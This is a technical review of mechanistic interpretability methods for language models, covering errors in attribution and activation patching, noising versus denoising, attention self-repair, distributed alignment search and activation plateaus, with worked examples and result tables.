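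Jafari and colleagues blame attribution patching's error on noisy gradients and the nonlinearity of layer normalisation. Normalisation can produce a zero gradient without a flat curve. For example, suppose a patch replaces the vector (10, 0) with (0, 10), and the metric is the first entry after dividing the vector by its length. The metric falls from 1 to 0. But 1 is its highest possible value, so its gradient at the start is zero and attribution patching predicts no change. If we hold the denominator at 10, as RelP does, the estimate is −10/10 = −1, which is exact.

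Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* by removing LayerNorm's nonlinearity from GPT-2 Small. They replaced the LayerNorm denominators with constants, one layer at a time, and fine-tuned the model to recover its performance. They then compared attribution patching with activation patching on the residual stream, using 480 IOI prompts. Attribution patching was no more accurate than in a control model fine-tuned with LayerNorm left in. They conclude that the error probably comes from other nonlinearities.

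If that is right, RelP's gains in GPT-2 Small must come mainly from its GELU rule, since RelP has only one other rule. But the comparison isn't conclusive, because fine-tuning also changed how the model works. For example, fewer heads attended heavily to the first token. Testing RelP's two rules separately on the original model would be more direct, but Jafari and colleagues don't report such a test.

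On a subject–verb agreement task, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that RelP found more faithful connections than integrated gradients with ten steps. The version of RelP in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also treats attention weights as constants. This avoids the saturated softmax but gives every query and key a score of zero, because they affect the output only through the attention weights.

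### Learning the errors from a few exact measurements

A researcher can also correct the estimates without knowing what causes the errors. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang and Wang, with Minxing Zheng, patched a small sample of components and compared the results with the estimates. They found that on a given prompt, many components' errors have the same sign. Their method, Guided-AP, therefore adds the sample's median error to every unchecked estimate. It uses its remaining measurements on the components with the largest estimates.

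With 256 measurements for each 14,336-neuron layer of Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17–26% compared with spending the same computing time on the largest estimates alone. The improvement came from the sample, because taking the median error from the components with the largest estimates instead raised the average error in eight of nine settings.

Saturation makes estimates too close to zero, so it should produce positive errors for neurons that raise the metric and negative errors for those that lower it. The errors instead share a sign, which fits better with a cause common to many neurons, such as the response of the network downstream. This supports Zhang and Wang's broader claim, although the experiments don't identify that cause.

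Errors also recur from prompt to prompt. For attention heads in two Qwen models, Zhang and colleagues used measurements on some prompts to correct the estimate of each head's average effect on other prompts. This reduced the error by 75–79% on factual completion. But on IOI in Qwen2.5 it increased the error by 52%, probably because they had mostly measured heads with large estimates, whose errors weren't typical.

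Learning the correction from curvature alone, estimated at the starting point, reduced the error on factual completion by 46%. The starting curvature therefore explains a substantial part of the recurring error, but probably not all of it. Comparing the two figures doesn't precisely measure the rest, because the curvature estimates were noisy and covered all the heads, while the exact measurements covered only 13–18% of them.

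Guided-AP isn't designed to find false negatives. If a neuron has a large effect but an estimate near zero, the method measures it exactly only if it happens to fall in the sample. But in Gemma-2-9B, checking the largest estimates found nearly all of the ten neurons with the largest effects, so saturation can't have hidden many of the most important neurons. The experiments didn't include queries and keys, where Kramár and colleagues found most of their false negatives.

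## Does activation patching find what gradients miss?

Activation patching finds effects that gradients miss because of unit saturation. It makes the full change to the activation and reruns the model, so its result doesn't depend on the slope at the starting point. In the earlier example of saturated attention, activation patching finds the key that attribution patching misses.

Activation patching measures the effect of only one particular change, though. The effect is close to zero if the clean and corrupted values lie on the same flat stretch, or if both prompts give the component the same value. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". This finds components that depend on which leader the prompt names, but it misses any component that makes the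 model answer with a country, because that component does the same thing on both prompts.

### Which prompt to patch into which

Researchers can put corrupted values into the clean run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call noising, or clean values into the corrupted run, which they call denoising. Noising tests whether the model needs a component's clean value to keep the behaviour, while denoising tests whether that value is enough to restore it.

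The two directions can produce different results. Suppose two inputs are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The function ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) behaves like an AND gate, since it outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) behaves like an OR gate. The table compares the effect of patching one input with the gradient's estimate from the same starting point.

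| Circuit | Noising: true effect | Noising: gradient estimate | Denoising: true effect | Denoising: gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 |

Noising finds both inputs of the AND gate and neither input of the OR gate, and denoising does the reverse. The gradient agrees with the patch in every cell, so here switching between noising and denoising finds the missed inputs, but replacing the gradient with a patch does not.

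Transformers contain versions of both gates. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Noising finds the head, the neuron and both words. Denoising finds only the neuron, because its clean value already includes the result of the earlier steps. Restoring an earlier step alone leaves the other word corrupted.

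Something similar may happen with factual recall in GPT-2 XL. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, restored the outputs of three, five or ten neighbouring MLP layers together. The peak effect was 1.40 to 1.75 times the sum of the effects from restoring the same layers one at a time. These effects were measured in probability, which is not itself additive, but the joint effect was typically at least 20% larger than the sum with other settings too.

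Zhang and Nanda tested only denoising. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, uses noising by default. A researcher who doesn't know whether a circuit contains AND gates or OR gates needs both noising and denoising.

### How to corrupt the prompt

Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting a prompt: swapping a key word for a similar one, and adding random noise to the word's embedding. On factual recall in GPT-2 XL, the peak effect of the middle MLP layers was two to five times as high with noise as with swapping.

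Adding noise may disrupt more than the information under study. In indirect object identification, the model reads a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" and should answer "Mary". Some of GPT-2 Small's attention heads, called name movers, attend to the right name and copy it. On clean prompts, these heads gave Mary an average attention weight of 0.58. Swapping the second "John" for "Mary" made them attend to John in the same way. Adding noise instead split their attention between the two names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21.

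Zhang and Nanda then restored the clean values of the heads that direct the name movers' attention. This recovered the full logit difference after a swap (1.04, where 1 is the clean model's level) but only 0.49 after noise. Patching can therefore understate a component's importance because the corruption has broken something else. Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps where possible, and *reward-lens* includes a similar warning about replacing activations with zeros.

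The choice of which words to change also matters. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John", they detected at most one of the three name movers. When they changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead, almost every technique they tried found all three.

### A patch can saturate the metric

A patch can have a large effect inside the model and still barely change a token's probability or log-probability, because both flatten once that probability is close to 1. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example with GPT-2 Medium and the Eiffel Tower, the log-probability levelled off after layer 17.

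Probability also can't fall below zero, which can hide components that make the right answer less likely. GPT-2 Small has two such heads for indirect object identification. In Zhang and Nanda's corrupted run, the right name had an average probability of 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by 0.03 at most. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean, which here meant below −0.027. One harmful head scored −0.022, so they detected it only when they used the logit difference instead. With a stronger corruption that reduced the probability to 0.0005, they detected neither head using probability.

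Both papers recommend the logit difference. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, so a component that writes the same vector changes the logit difference by roughly the same amount whatever the other components do. The logit difference is also unaffected by anything that raises both answers' logits equally. In denoising, however, the corrupted run usually favours the wrong answer, so a patch that merely damages the model may lower that answer's logit and look like a partial recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore suggest checking the two logits separately.

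### When two attention scores do the same job

Better prompts and metrics don't solve redundancy. The main example in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* is an attention head with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three positions, whose values are 1, 1 and 0. The head outputs 1. Removing either of the first two scores moves its weight to the other of those two positions, so the output is still 1. Removing both moves the weight to the third position, and the output falls to 0. The paper calls this attention self-repair.

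The gradient is zero here as well, and extending the earlier two-position formula to any number of positions shows why. Let a(j) be the score of position j, s(j) its weight, and g(j) the derivative of the metric M with respect to that weight. Raising a(j) raises s(j) at the rate s(j)(1 − s(j)), and lowers every other weight s(k) at the rate s(j)s(k). The chain rule gives

∂M/∂a(j) = g(j)s(j)(1 − s(j)) − sum over k ≠ j of g(k)s(j)s(k)

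The weights sum to 1, so we can replace 1 − s(j) with the sum of the other weights. This gives

∂M/∂a(j) = s(j) × sum over k ≠ j of s(k)(g(j) − g(k))

In the example, g is 1, 1 and 0 at the three positions. For the first position, the term for the second position is zero because g(1) = g(2), and the term for the third is zero because s(3) = 0. Redundancy therefore makes both the gradient and the single patch fail, even though the softmax is not saturated.

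A version with finite scores shows how redundancy and saturation can combine. Suppose the three scores are 0, 0 and −6 on the clean prompt, and −12, −12 and −6 on the corrupted one. Patching one of the first two keys then changes its score by 12.

| Patch | True effect | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One corrupted key into the clean run | −0.001 | −0.007 |
| Both corrupted keys into the clean run | −0.99 | −0.015 |
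| One clean key into the corrupted run | +0.99 | +0.03 |

Starting from the clean run, the gradient and the single patch both miss the keys because the keys are redundant. Starting from the corrupted run, patching in clean activations (denoising) finds each key, but the gradient still misses them because almost all the attention is on the third position and the softmax is saturated.

The GIM paper looked for self-repair in language models among the top 1% of attention weights. It counted a case if at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and contributed nearly the same thing to the output. Every input contained such cases, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. In these cases, removing the two largest scores together had a larger effect than the two separate removals combined. Self-repair is therefore common, but the test covered only cases that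 met the condition for it, so it doesn't measure what share of important attention scores self-repair hides.

### Estimating the effect of a joint change

The same paper's remedy, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), runs the model normally but changes three steps when computing gradients.

1. It recomputes each softmax after dividing the scores by 2, which spreads the attention more evenly.
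2. It treats the denominator in layer normalisation as a constant, as RelP does.
3. It halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that both depend on the same input, such as queries and keys.

The first change targets self-repair. In the example above, it changes the estimate for one key in the clean run from −0.007 to −0.07, which is still far from the joint effect of −0.99 but may move the key up the ranking. In the corrupted run, where the problem is saturation, it also raises the estimate from 0.03 to 0.25. So if this change improves the results, we can't tell from that alone which of the two problems it solved.

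The third change corrects double counting. Suppose X = 3, the query is 4X = 12 and the key is 5X = 15. Their product is 180, and setting X to zero reduces it to zero. The gradient with respect to X is 4 × 15 + 5 × 12 = 120, so the linear estimate is 3 × 120 = 360, twice the true change. Halving the estimate gives the exact change here, but would be wrong for a component that affects only the query.

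The developers removed each change in turn, ranked the input words with what remained, and measured how much the prediction suffered without the top words. Averaged over five models and six datasets, the full method scored 0.67. It scored 0.66 without the softmax change, 0.55 without the normalisation change, and 0.36 without the halving. Self-repair in the softmax motivated GIM, but correcting it contributed least. The developers expect these results to carry over to circuits but didn't test this. The softmax change could matter more there for connections into queries and keys.

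### Better circuits, worse estimates

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark is a public test of circuit-finding methods that measures faithfulness at a range of circuit sizes. GIM beat the other gradient methods on it, with an average score of 2.13 over 11 combinations of model and task, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG and 0.93 for edge attribution patching.

Scores can exceed 1 because a circuit that leaves out harmful connections may outperform the full model. The benchmark's second measure penalises a circuit for performing either better or worse than the full model. GIM did only about as well as EAP-IG on that measure. Its lead on the first measure may come from separating helpful connections from harmful ones, as its developers suggest.

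Zhang and Wang found almost the opposite when they tested GIM in their error study. They compared its scores with the effects of patching single attention heads. For the five most important heads, GIM had a larger error than plain attribution patching in 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. On indirect object identification in GPT-2, its error was 54.7%, compared with 18.1% for attribution patching. GIM's top five or ten heads also included fewer of the true top heads in 17 of 18 comparisons. In a smaller test on Pythia-410M with 20 prompts, however, GIM reduced the error over all heads from 4.4% to 2.6%.

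Both results can be right because GIM estimates a different quantity. In the clean run of the attention example, patching one key has a true effect of −0.001, so −0.07 is a much worse estimate of the single-patch effect than −0.007. But a circuit test replaces everything outside the circuit at once. If both keys have scores near zero, both are left out of the circuit, and the output collapses when they are replaced together. A method that overstates their separate effects can keep them in the circuit.

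If this argument is right, exact patching of one connection at a time should sometimes produce poor circuits, and it does. The table gives the benchmark's first measure. The five-step column shows Zhang and Wang's curvature correction, which estimates the effects of single connections. The other columns come from the GIM paper. The two papers' EAP-IG scores agree to within 0.1, so the columns should be roughly comparable.

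| Model and task | Exact patching of single connections | EAP-IG | Five-step correction | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 2.30 | 1.85 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, indirect object | 1.21 | 1.63 | 1.76 | 2.02 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.33 | 2.47 |
| Gemma-2-2B, indirect object | not run | 3.20 | 2.15 | 3.54 |
| Gemma-2-2B, multiple choice | not run | 1.64 | 1.97 | 2.52 |
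| Gemma-2-2B, easy science questions | not run | 1.53 | 1.94 | 2.36 |

On both Qwen tasks, exact patching did worse than every approximation in the table. Redundancy could explain some of this but probably not all, because the five-step correction scored well above the exact single-connection effects it should approach. The two papers may have implemented the patches differently, or the approximation's errors may happen to help.

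Zhang and Wang describe only GIM's change to the softmax, so it is also unclear how much of the method they tested. GIM itself relies on the crude assumption that every intervention changes all the interacting attention scores together. Its developers acknowledge that this may fail for some inputs, and that the single-patch effect is the right target when only one score would change.

### Repair by layer normalisation

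Self-repair also has sources other than attention. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured how much each attention head adds directly to the logit of the correct next token, then replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text. If a head had been adding 0.5 but the logit fell by only 0.2, later components had made up the other 0.3.

The test covered several families of models, using a million tokens of ordinary text for most of them. Many heads in later layers showed repair on average, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the repair overcompensated and the logit rose.

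Rushing and Nanda had expected later heads and MLPs to do nearly all of the repair. But the final layer normalisation, which only rescales the residual stream, accounted for possibly 30% of it. If S is the normalising factor before the replacement and S′ the factor after it, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Removing a head's output often makes the residual stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything left in the stream gets larger. Suppose the original logit is 15, removing the head directly lowers it by 0.5, and the ratio of the old divisor to the new one, S/S′, is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's direct effect.

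This problem affects the logit difference less, because the first term is proportional to the difference between two logits. If that difference is 3 instead of 15, rescaling restores only 0.06.

The result also depends on what replaces the activation. Rushing and Nanda studied the 2% of tokens on which one head in Pythia-160M had the largest direct effect. The normalising factor fell on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, and on all of them when they replaced it with zeros. For another head in that model, replacing the output with zeros could raise the correct logit even when the head had been helping.

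Later methods such as GIM and RelP exclude this rescaling from their estimates. Rescaling reduces both the activation patching effect and the gradient, so it can cause activation patching and attribution patching to miss the same component without making their results differ. It therefore need not be a cause of attribution patching's errors, which is consistent with Baroni and colleagues' test result.

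### When part of a state has more effect than the whole

Researchers sometimes use distributed alignment search (DAS) to train a direction d in the residual stream so that patching only along d makes the output follow the other prompt. If Δ is the difference between the two prompts' states, the patch adds d(d · Δ) instead of all of Δ. These partial patches often change the output more than replacing the whole state does, but that does not by itself show that DAS has found something ordinary patching missed.

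*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, November 2026) explains the excess differently. Let Δ = (1, 0), and suppose the metric is the sum of the state's two coordinates. Patching the whole state raises the metric by 1. The direction d = (0.924, 0.383) lies halfway between Δ and the metric's gradient, (1, 1). Patching along d raises the metric by 0.924 × 1.307 = 1.207. The remaining part of Δ, at right angles to d, contributes −0.207, and the two parts add up to 1.

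The partial patch has a larger effect than the whole-state patch because it omits a change that would have cancelled part of that effect. It moves the second coordinate by 0.354, although that coordinate is the same on both prompts. If the metric depended only on the second coordinate, patching the whole state would have no effect, but patching along a learned direction could still raise the metric by 0.5.

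The size of this excess depends on the training objective. At the last state before the output, patching the whole state reproduces the other prompt's output exactly. Directions trained to make the other prompt's answer as likely as possible had median effects 1.64 to 3.00 times as large as that patch's effect, depending on the model. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the size of the whole-state effect, the result was typically within 3% of it.

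In six small models, learned directions had significantly larger effects than whole-state patches at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. At 4,300 sites, learned directions had an effect but whole-state patching showed none, though their median effect at these sites was only 4% of the total difference between the prompts.

Some of the excess involves attention weights that start near zero. Let a be the gradient of an attention score with respect to the patched state. To first order, a whole-state patch changes the score by a · Δ. A patch along d changes it by (a · d)(d · Δ), which can be as large as

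½(a · Δ + ‖a‖‖Δ‖)

Suppose a and Δ are at right angles, ‖a‖‖Δ‖ = 16, and the attention weight is 0.0025. The whole-state patch leaves the weight at 0.0025. Patching along the best direction raises the score by 8 and the weight to 0.88. The learned patch pushes the softmax out of its flat region, where the actual difference between the prompts would have left it. The large effect shows what the model can do when someone edits its state, but not that the model uses that route when the prompt changes.

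Attention accounted for much of the excess in practice. Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the patches with all later attention weights frozen, which removed 58% of the excess but little of the whole-state effect. The formula is less well supported. It covers only the first layer that reads the patched state, and it was no better than simpler measures at predicting where the effect ran through attention.

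Redundancy might hide a site's effect from a whole-state patch. To check this, Tanyel and Ayvaz also patched each site together with one other part of the sentence and kept the larger result. The learned directions still had larger effects at 15,998 sites. This check could still miss redundancy among three or more parts.

Researchers disagree about whether such effects are illusions or evidence of latent structure in the model. Either way, a larger effect is not better evidence that the model uses a direction, because the training objective rewards larger effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the effect of patching each learned direction alongside the effect of patching the whole state at the same site, and repeating the patch with attention frozen.

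### Screening with gradients and checking with patches

The usual compromise is to screen components with gradients and patch the top ones. Zhang and Wang add a reliability score that flags components for correction. On indirect object identification in GPT-2, correcting only the flagged components achieved 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation. But the results depend on the threshold. A stricter one flagged 7% to 19% of components in three other models and reduced the median error by only 10% to 30%.

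Heimersheim and Nanda recommend testing a candidate circuit's faithfulness on varied prompts. Because this test corrupts everything outside the circuit at once, it detects when a circuit leaves out both components of a redundant pair. But if the circuit includes just one of them, the behaviour survives and the other stays undiscovered. If someone later disables the known component to stop the behaviour, its backup may take over.

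Backup components often compensate only partly for a lost effect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that they restore about 70% of it, and the remaining 30% can still be large enough to notice. When a backup compensates completely, noising reveals the effect only if it changes both components together. Testing every pair is manageable for GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs, but a single layer of 14,336 neurons has about 103 million.

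Denoising can find each member of such a pair with one run, but only if the screen hasn't already discarded it. In the attention example, the gradient estimates from both ends are so small that a screen based on either could discard both keys.

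## Why do small changes to a model's internal state often have little effect?

The prompts "The house was big" and "The house was in" differ only in their last word. When GPT-2 Large processes them, the residual streams after an early layer also differ only at the last token. Blending the two vectors at that token in different proportions gives a series of states leading from one prompt to the other. We can insert each blend back into the model and compare the resulting logits with those of the two original prompts.

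As the internal state moves from the first prompt's to the second's, the output can hardly change at first, then switch abruptly to something close to the second prompt's output, and then hardly change again. The two flat stretches are activation plateaus. Some pairs of prompts give a nearly straight line instead, with the output changing steadily.

### Stable regions

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) reported the effect in GPT-2 Small. They took the activation vector after the first layer at the last token of a short text and rotated it in random directions, keeping its length fixed. The KL divergence between the original and new predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. When they started from an artificial vector with the same statistics as real activations, the divergence rose immediately.

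The choice of metric partly explains why small changes have little effect. KL divergence has a gradient of zero at the unchanged state and grows with the square of the change when changes are small, so a change one-tenth the size has one-hundredth the effect. But the same metric rose immediately from the artificial starting points, so it can't be the whole explanation.

Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) avoided the problem in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* by measuring how far the final layer's state moved. They too found the clearest plateaus around real activations. The plateaus were weaker around artificial states built from the directions learned by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many separate features, even when the combination of features resembled a real one.

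*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) extended the blending experiment to OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from English books. The jump in the median curve was steeper in larger models. In untrained OLMo models the curve was close to a straight line, and it sharpened as training progressed. Models therefore learn these plateaus during training rather than getting them from the transformer design alone.

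Janiak and colleagues call the flat areas stable regions. They compared these with polytopes, which are much smaller regions in which no neuron switches on or off. In Qwen2-0.5B, gradually blending the internal state for one prompt into the state for another typically crossed one boundary between stable regions, but by the end, hundreds or thousands of the gates that control the model's MLP neurons had changed sign.

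That count covers only the last layer and compares only the two ends of the path, so it doesn't show how many gates flipped on the flat stretches and how many at the jump. In GPT-2 Large, neurons switched on or off only moderately more often around the jump.

It is less clear what the regions represent. Janiak and colleagues suggest that the regions follow differences in meaning, because pairs of similar prompts, such as one ending in "a cloud of mist" and one ending in "a cloud of dust", gave straight lines. But the researchers divided each curve by its own final value, so a straight line doesn't show whether the total change was small.

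The last token may also affect the curve's shape more than the passage's meaning does. In the random pairs with the gentlest curves, both passages consistently ended in the same token, even when they had nothing else in common. This makes sense if the vector at the last position still mostly reflects its own token after one layer.

### A doubtful result about directions

Heimersheim and Mendel also found that plateaus ended sooner when they moved a state towards another real activation than when they moved it towards an artificial one. They took this as a sign that the model is especially sensitive to its own features.

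Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in the comparison. Moving a fraction t of the way from the original state to a target gives

(1 − t) × original + t × target

so the intervention removes part of the original state as well as adding something new. To separate the two, they took the difference between two other activations and added that instead. With this change, directions built from real activations had almost the same effect as directions built from artificial ones.

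Both sets of directions in the earlier experiment had included the subtraction, so it isn't obvious why the subtraction favoured the real targets. Still, a difference that nearly vanishes under a fairer comparison is poor evidence for special directions, and Heimersheim has added a note of doubt to the original report. Plateaus still appeared at the start of many of Lee and Heimersheim's curves.

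### Tracing plateaus to the MLPs

In 2025, researchers looked for the source of the plateaus by recording the state after each of GPT-2 Large's 36 layers. They found that the plateaus build up gradually, as each layer flattens the ends of the curve a little and steepens the middle. The strength of the plateaus depends mostly on the number of layers between the blend and the measurement, although early layers have a somewhat stronger effect than late ones.

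They then froze the attention outputs in every layer, replacing each with its average over the whole series of blends so that it could not vary along the path. The plateaus remained. When they instead froze the MLP outputs in the same way, the plateaus disappeared.

Attention doesn't seem to cause these plateaus, although it could in principle. If a blend moves a head's attention from one token to another, the softmax produces the same flat–steep–flat curve, and this saturation causes attribution patching to miss many queries and keys. Recomputing the attention softmax exactly, as AtP* does, would therefore leave the plateaus in place. However, the published curves are examples from individual prompt pairs, and attention may matter more for others.

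Layer normalisation isn't necessary for this effect either. The curves looked almost the same in a version of GPT-2 Large from which Baroni and colleagues had removed it. But the model was originally trained with layer normalisation, so other parts of the network may have taken over some of its role during the later fine-tuning.

The measured sensitivity of each MLP's output to small changes in its input peaked around the jump across layers. Because each layer acts on the output of the one before, these sensitivities roughly multiply.

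### A plateau without a flat layer

A small calculation shows how much this multiplication can do. Let t be the state's position between two prompts, from 0 at the first to 1 at the second, and suppose that every layer moves it to

t − 0.4 × t(1 − t)(1 − 2t)

The slope of this function is 0.6 at either end and 1.2 in the middle, so no layer is flat anywhere, and each is only twice as sensitive in the middle as at the ends. The table shows where different starting positions end up.

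| Starting position | After 1 layer | After 5 layers | After 10 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.071 | 0.013 | 0.001 |
| 0.2 | 0.162 | 0.044 | 0.004 |
| 0.3 | 0.266 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 0.4 | 0.381 | 0.269 | 0.088 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.6 | 0.619 | 0.731 | 0.912 |

A single layer's response is close to linear, with a slope of 0.6 at the start of the path and 1.2 in the middle. These slopes multiply across layers, so after ten layers the slope is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006, at the start and 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, in the middle. As a result, the first 30% of the path produces less than 2% of the total change, while the stretch from 40% to 60% produces more than 80%.

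The calculation shows that a network can have a pronounced activation plateau without any saturated units, so looking for saturated units is an unreliable way to find plateaus. Real MLPs contain many switched-off neurons, though, and these may contribute to their plateaus.

Some small changes also fade because of their direction. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed the derivative of each layer's output with respect to its input in three language models, then multiplied these matrices together to get the combined effect of all the layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, this effect was concentrated in about seven of the 4,096 directions. Training caused most of this concentration. The effective number of directions was 326 in an untrained OLMo model and about 42 in the trained one.

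If exactly seven directions mattered, a random vector would have only about 4% of its length in them (the square root of 7/4,096). A random push would then change the final state much less than an equal push in one of the seven. This differs from a plateau, where a large enough push starts to have more effect. In a purely linear network, the effect of a push in an ineffective direction would stay small relative to the size of the push, however large it was. Fernando and Guitchounts measured derivatives, so we can't tell from their result what a large change would do.

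### The error-correction account

One explanation for why a model would learn to ignore small changes starts from superposition, the idea that models represent more features than they have dimensions. They can do this by giving each feature a direction that overlaps slightly with the others. This overlap causes interference, because every active feature also produces a weak signal along the directions of many inactive features.

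Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, study interference between features mathematically, using random feature directions and no language model. When k features are active in d dimensions, the interference in the reading of any one feature is on the order of √(k/d), on a scale where a fully active feature reads 1. Heimersheim and Mendel assume that roughly 100 features are active at a time, which would give interference of about 0.36 in GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions.

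If each layer passed this noise on and added more, it could soon drown out the real features. A neuron with a threshold can filter out the noise. For example, ReLU(x − 0.5) turns a reading of 0.36 into 0 and a reading of 1 into 0.5.

The same mechanism would create plateaus. A random push of length 1 changes each feature's reading by about 1/√768, or 0.04, so few readings cross their thresholds. A push of the same length along one feature's direction changes that feature's reading by 1. On this account, unit saturation contributes to the plateaus, because a neuron below its threshold is on the flat part of its activation curve.

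### Plateau-breaking angles

The account predicts that a push along one feature will end the plateau sooner than an equally large push split between two. Researchers can test this without knowing a model's true features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did so in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (June 2026), mainly on Gemma-2-9B.

They rotated the state at layer 2 towards a chosen direction and measured the response, which is how far the state at the second-to-last layer moved. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation at which the response passes a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the maximum response of the less responsive direction. They found the angle for each direction alone (α₁ and α₂) and then for mixtures of the two.

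Let φ set the proportions of the mixture, from 0° for the first direction alone to 90° for the second, and let α be the mixture's plateau-breaking angle. They fitted the exponent p in

(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)ᵖ + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)ᵖ = 1

If p = 2, only the total size of the push matters, after adjusting for each direction's sensitivity. If p is very large, each direction has an independent threshold. When α₁ and α₂ are equal, an even mixture needs a push 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as either direction alone, measured by the sine of the angle. This factor is 1 at p = 2 and approaches 1.41 as p grows.

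They tried three kinds of direction that might correspond to features: contrastive directions, which are differences of means, like many steering vectors; directions found by MELBO, a method that searches for directions with a large effect on later layers; and directions from a sparse autoencoder. For comparison, they used random directions, differences between randomly paired texts, and principal components, the directions in which activations vary most. The last column of the table applies the factor above to the median exponent.

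| Type of direction | Mean p (95% interval) | Median p | Extra push for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 2.30 | 4.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 2.19 | 3.1% |
| MELBO | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 2.16 | 2.6% |
| Random differences | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Random | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Principal components | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | 1.97 | −0.5% |

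The contrastive result is the strongest. It held in all six models tested, at four layers, and with other metrics and thresholds. Gradually rotating the contrastive directions towards random ones lowered p from about 2.4 to 2. The evidence for MELBO is weaker, since its interval overlaps with the one for random differences.

The comparison also avoids much of the problem that undermined the earlier result on sensitive directions. At a given angle, the rotation shrinks the original state by the same amount whatever the direction, so the subtraction can't bias the comparison towards one kind of direction.

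But the effect is small, since at p = 2.3 a mixture needs a push only about 5% larger than a pure direction does. That is much closer to the result expected with no preference than with independent thresholds. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that 2.3 is probably an underestimate, because contrastive directions only approximate the model's real features. In a two-layer toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 for the true directions and fell to 2.3–2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. Imperfect directions could therefore hide a larger exponent in language models, but the toy network doesn't show that they do.

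An exponent above 2 matters for the theory because error correction under superposition would require the response to single out more features than the stream has dimensions. At p = 2, the response can't do this because it depends on dᵀAd, where d is the direction and A is a matrix with at most as many nonzero eigenvalues as the stream has dimensions.

### What the exponent leaves open

The evidence for plateaus comes from the response curves. The exponent describes the shape of the boundary but doesn't measure how flat the region inside it is. Even a response that rose in a straight line would reach half its maximum at some angle, so one could calculate a "plateau-breaking" angle and an exponent without any plateau.

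In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with high exponents and found some that didn't otherwise behave like features, so p > 2 is not enough to identify a feature. They also acknowledge that plateaus might reflect a more general robustness that the model learned. For example, real activations might lie on a curved surface, and later layers might move nearby states back onto it.

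A commenter on Heimersheim and Mendel's original report made the related objection that we should expect a model's behaviour to be stable around real activations whether or not it uses superposition, because a model that answers correctly must give similar outputs for many slightly different inputs. Heimersheim agreed that the plateaus can't establish that the model uses superposition, but replied that the objection doesn't explain how the network achieves this stability.

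The MLP experiments partly answer that question by showing where the flattening happens and how it accumulates, but error correction and general robustness could both work through MLPs. For attribution and steering, which explanation is correct matters less than the shape of the curve.

### Gradients on a plateau

In the ten-layer calculation, replacing the whole state changes the output by 1, but a linear estimate from the gradient at the original state predicts a change of 0.006. The gradient at the replacement state gives an equally small estimate, so you would need gradients from points in between to detect the error.

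Activation patching correctly measures the effect of replacing the whole state, but it can still miss the contributions of individual components. Suppose two components each move the state 0.3 of the way towards the other prompt's state. Patching either one alone changes the output by 0.016, while patching both changes it by 0.912. The plateau makes them behave like the inputs of an AND gate, so denoising them one at a time would not identify either component.

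A plateau can distort a gradient-based ranking of components when they lie at different depths, though the ranking may survive if their gradients shrink by a similar factor. At the plateau, each later layer multiplies a component's gradient by 0.6. If a component adds its output just before the last two of the ten layers, its gradient falls to 0.6², or 0.36, of its original size. With nine layers still to come, it falls to about 0.01. Gradients therefore probably underrate early components in particular.

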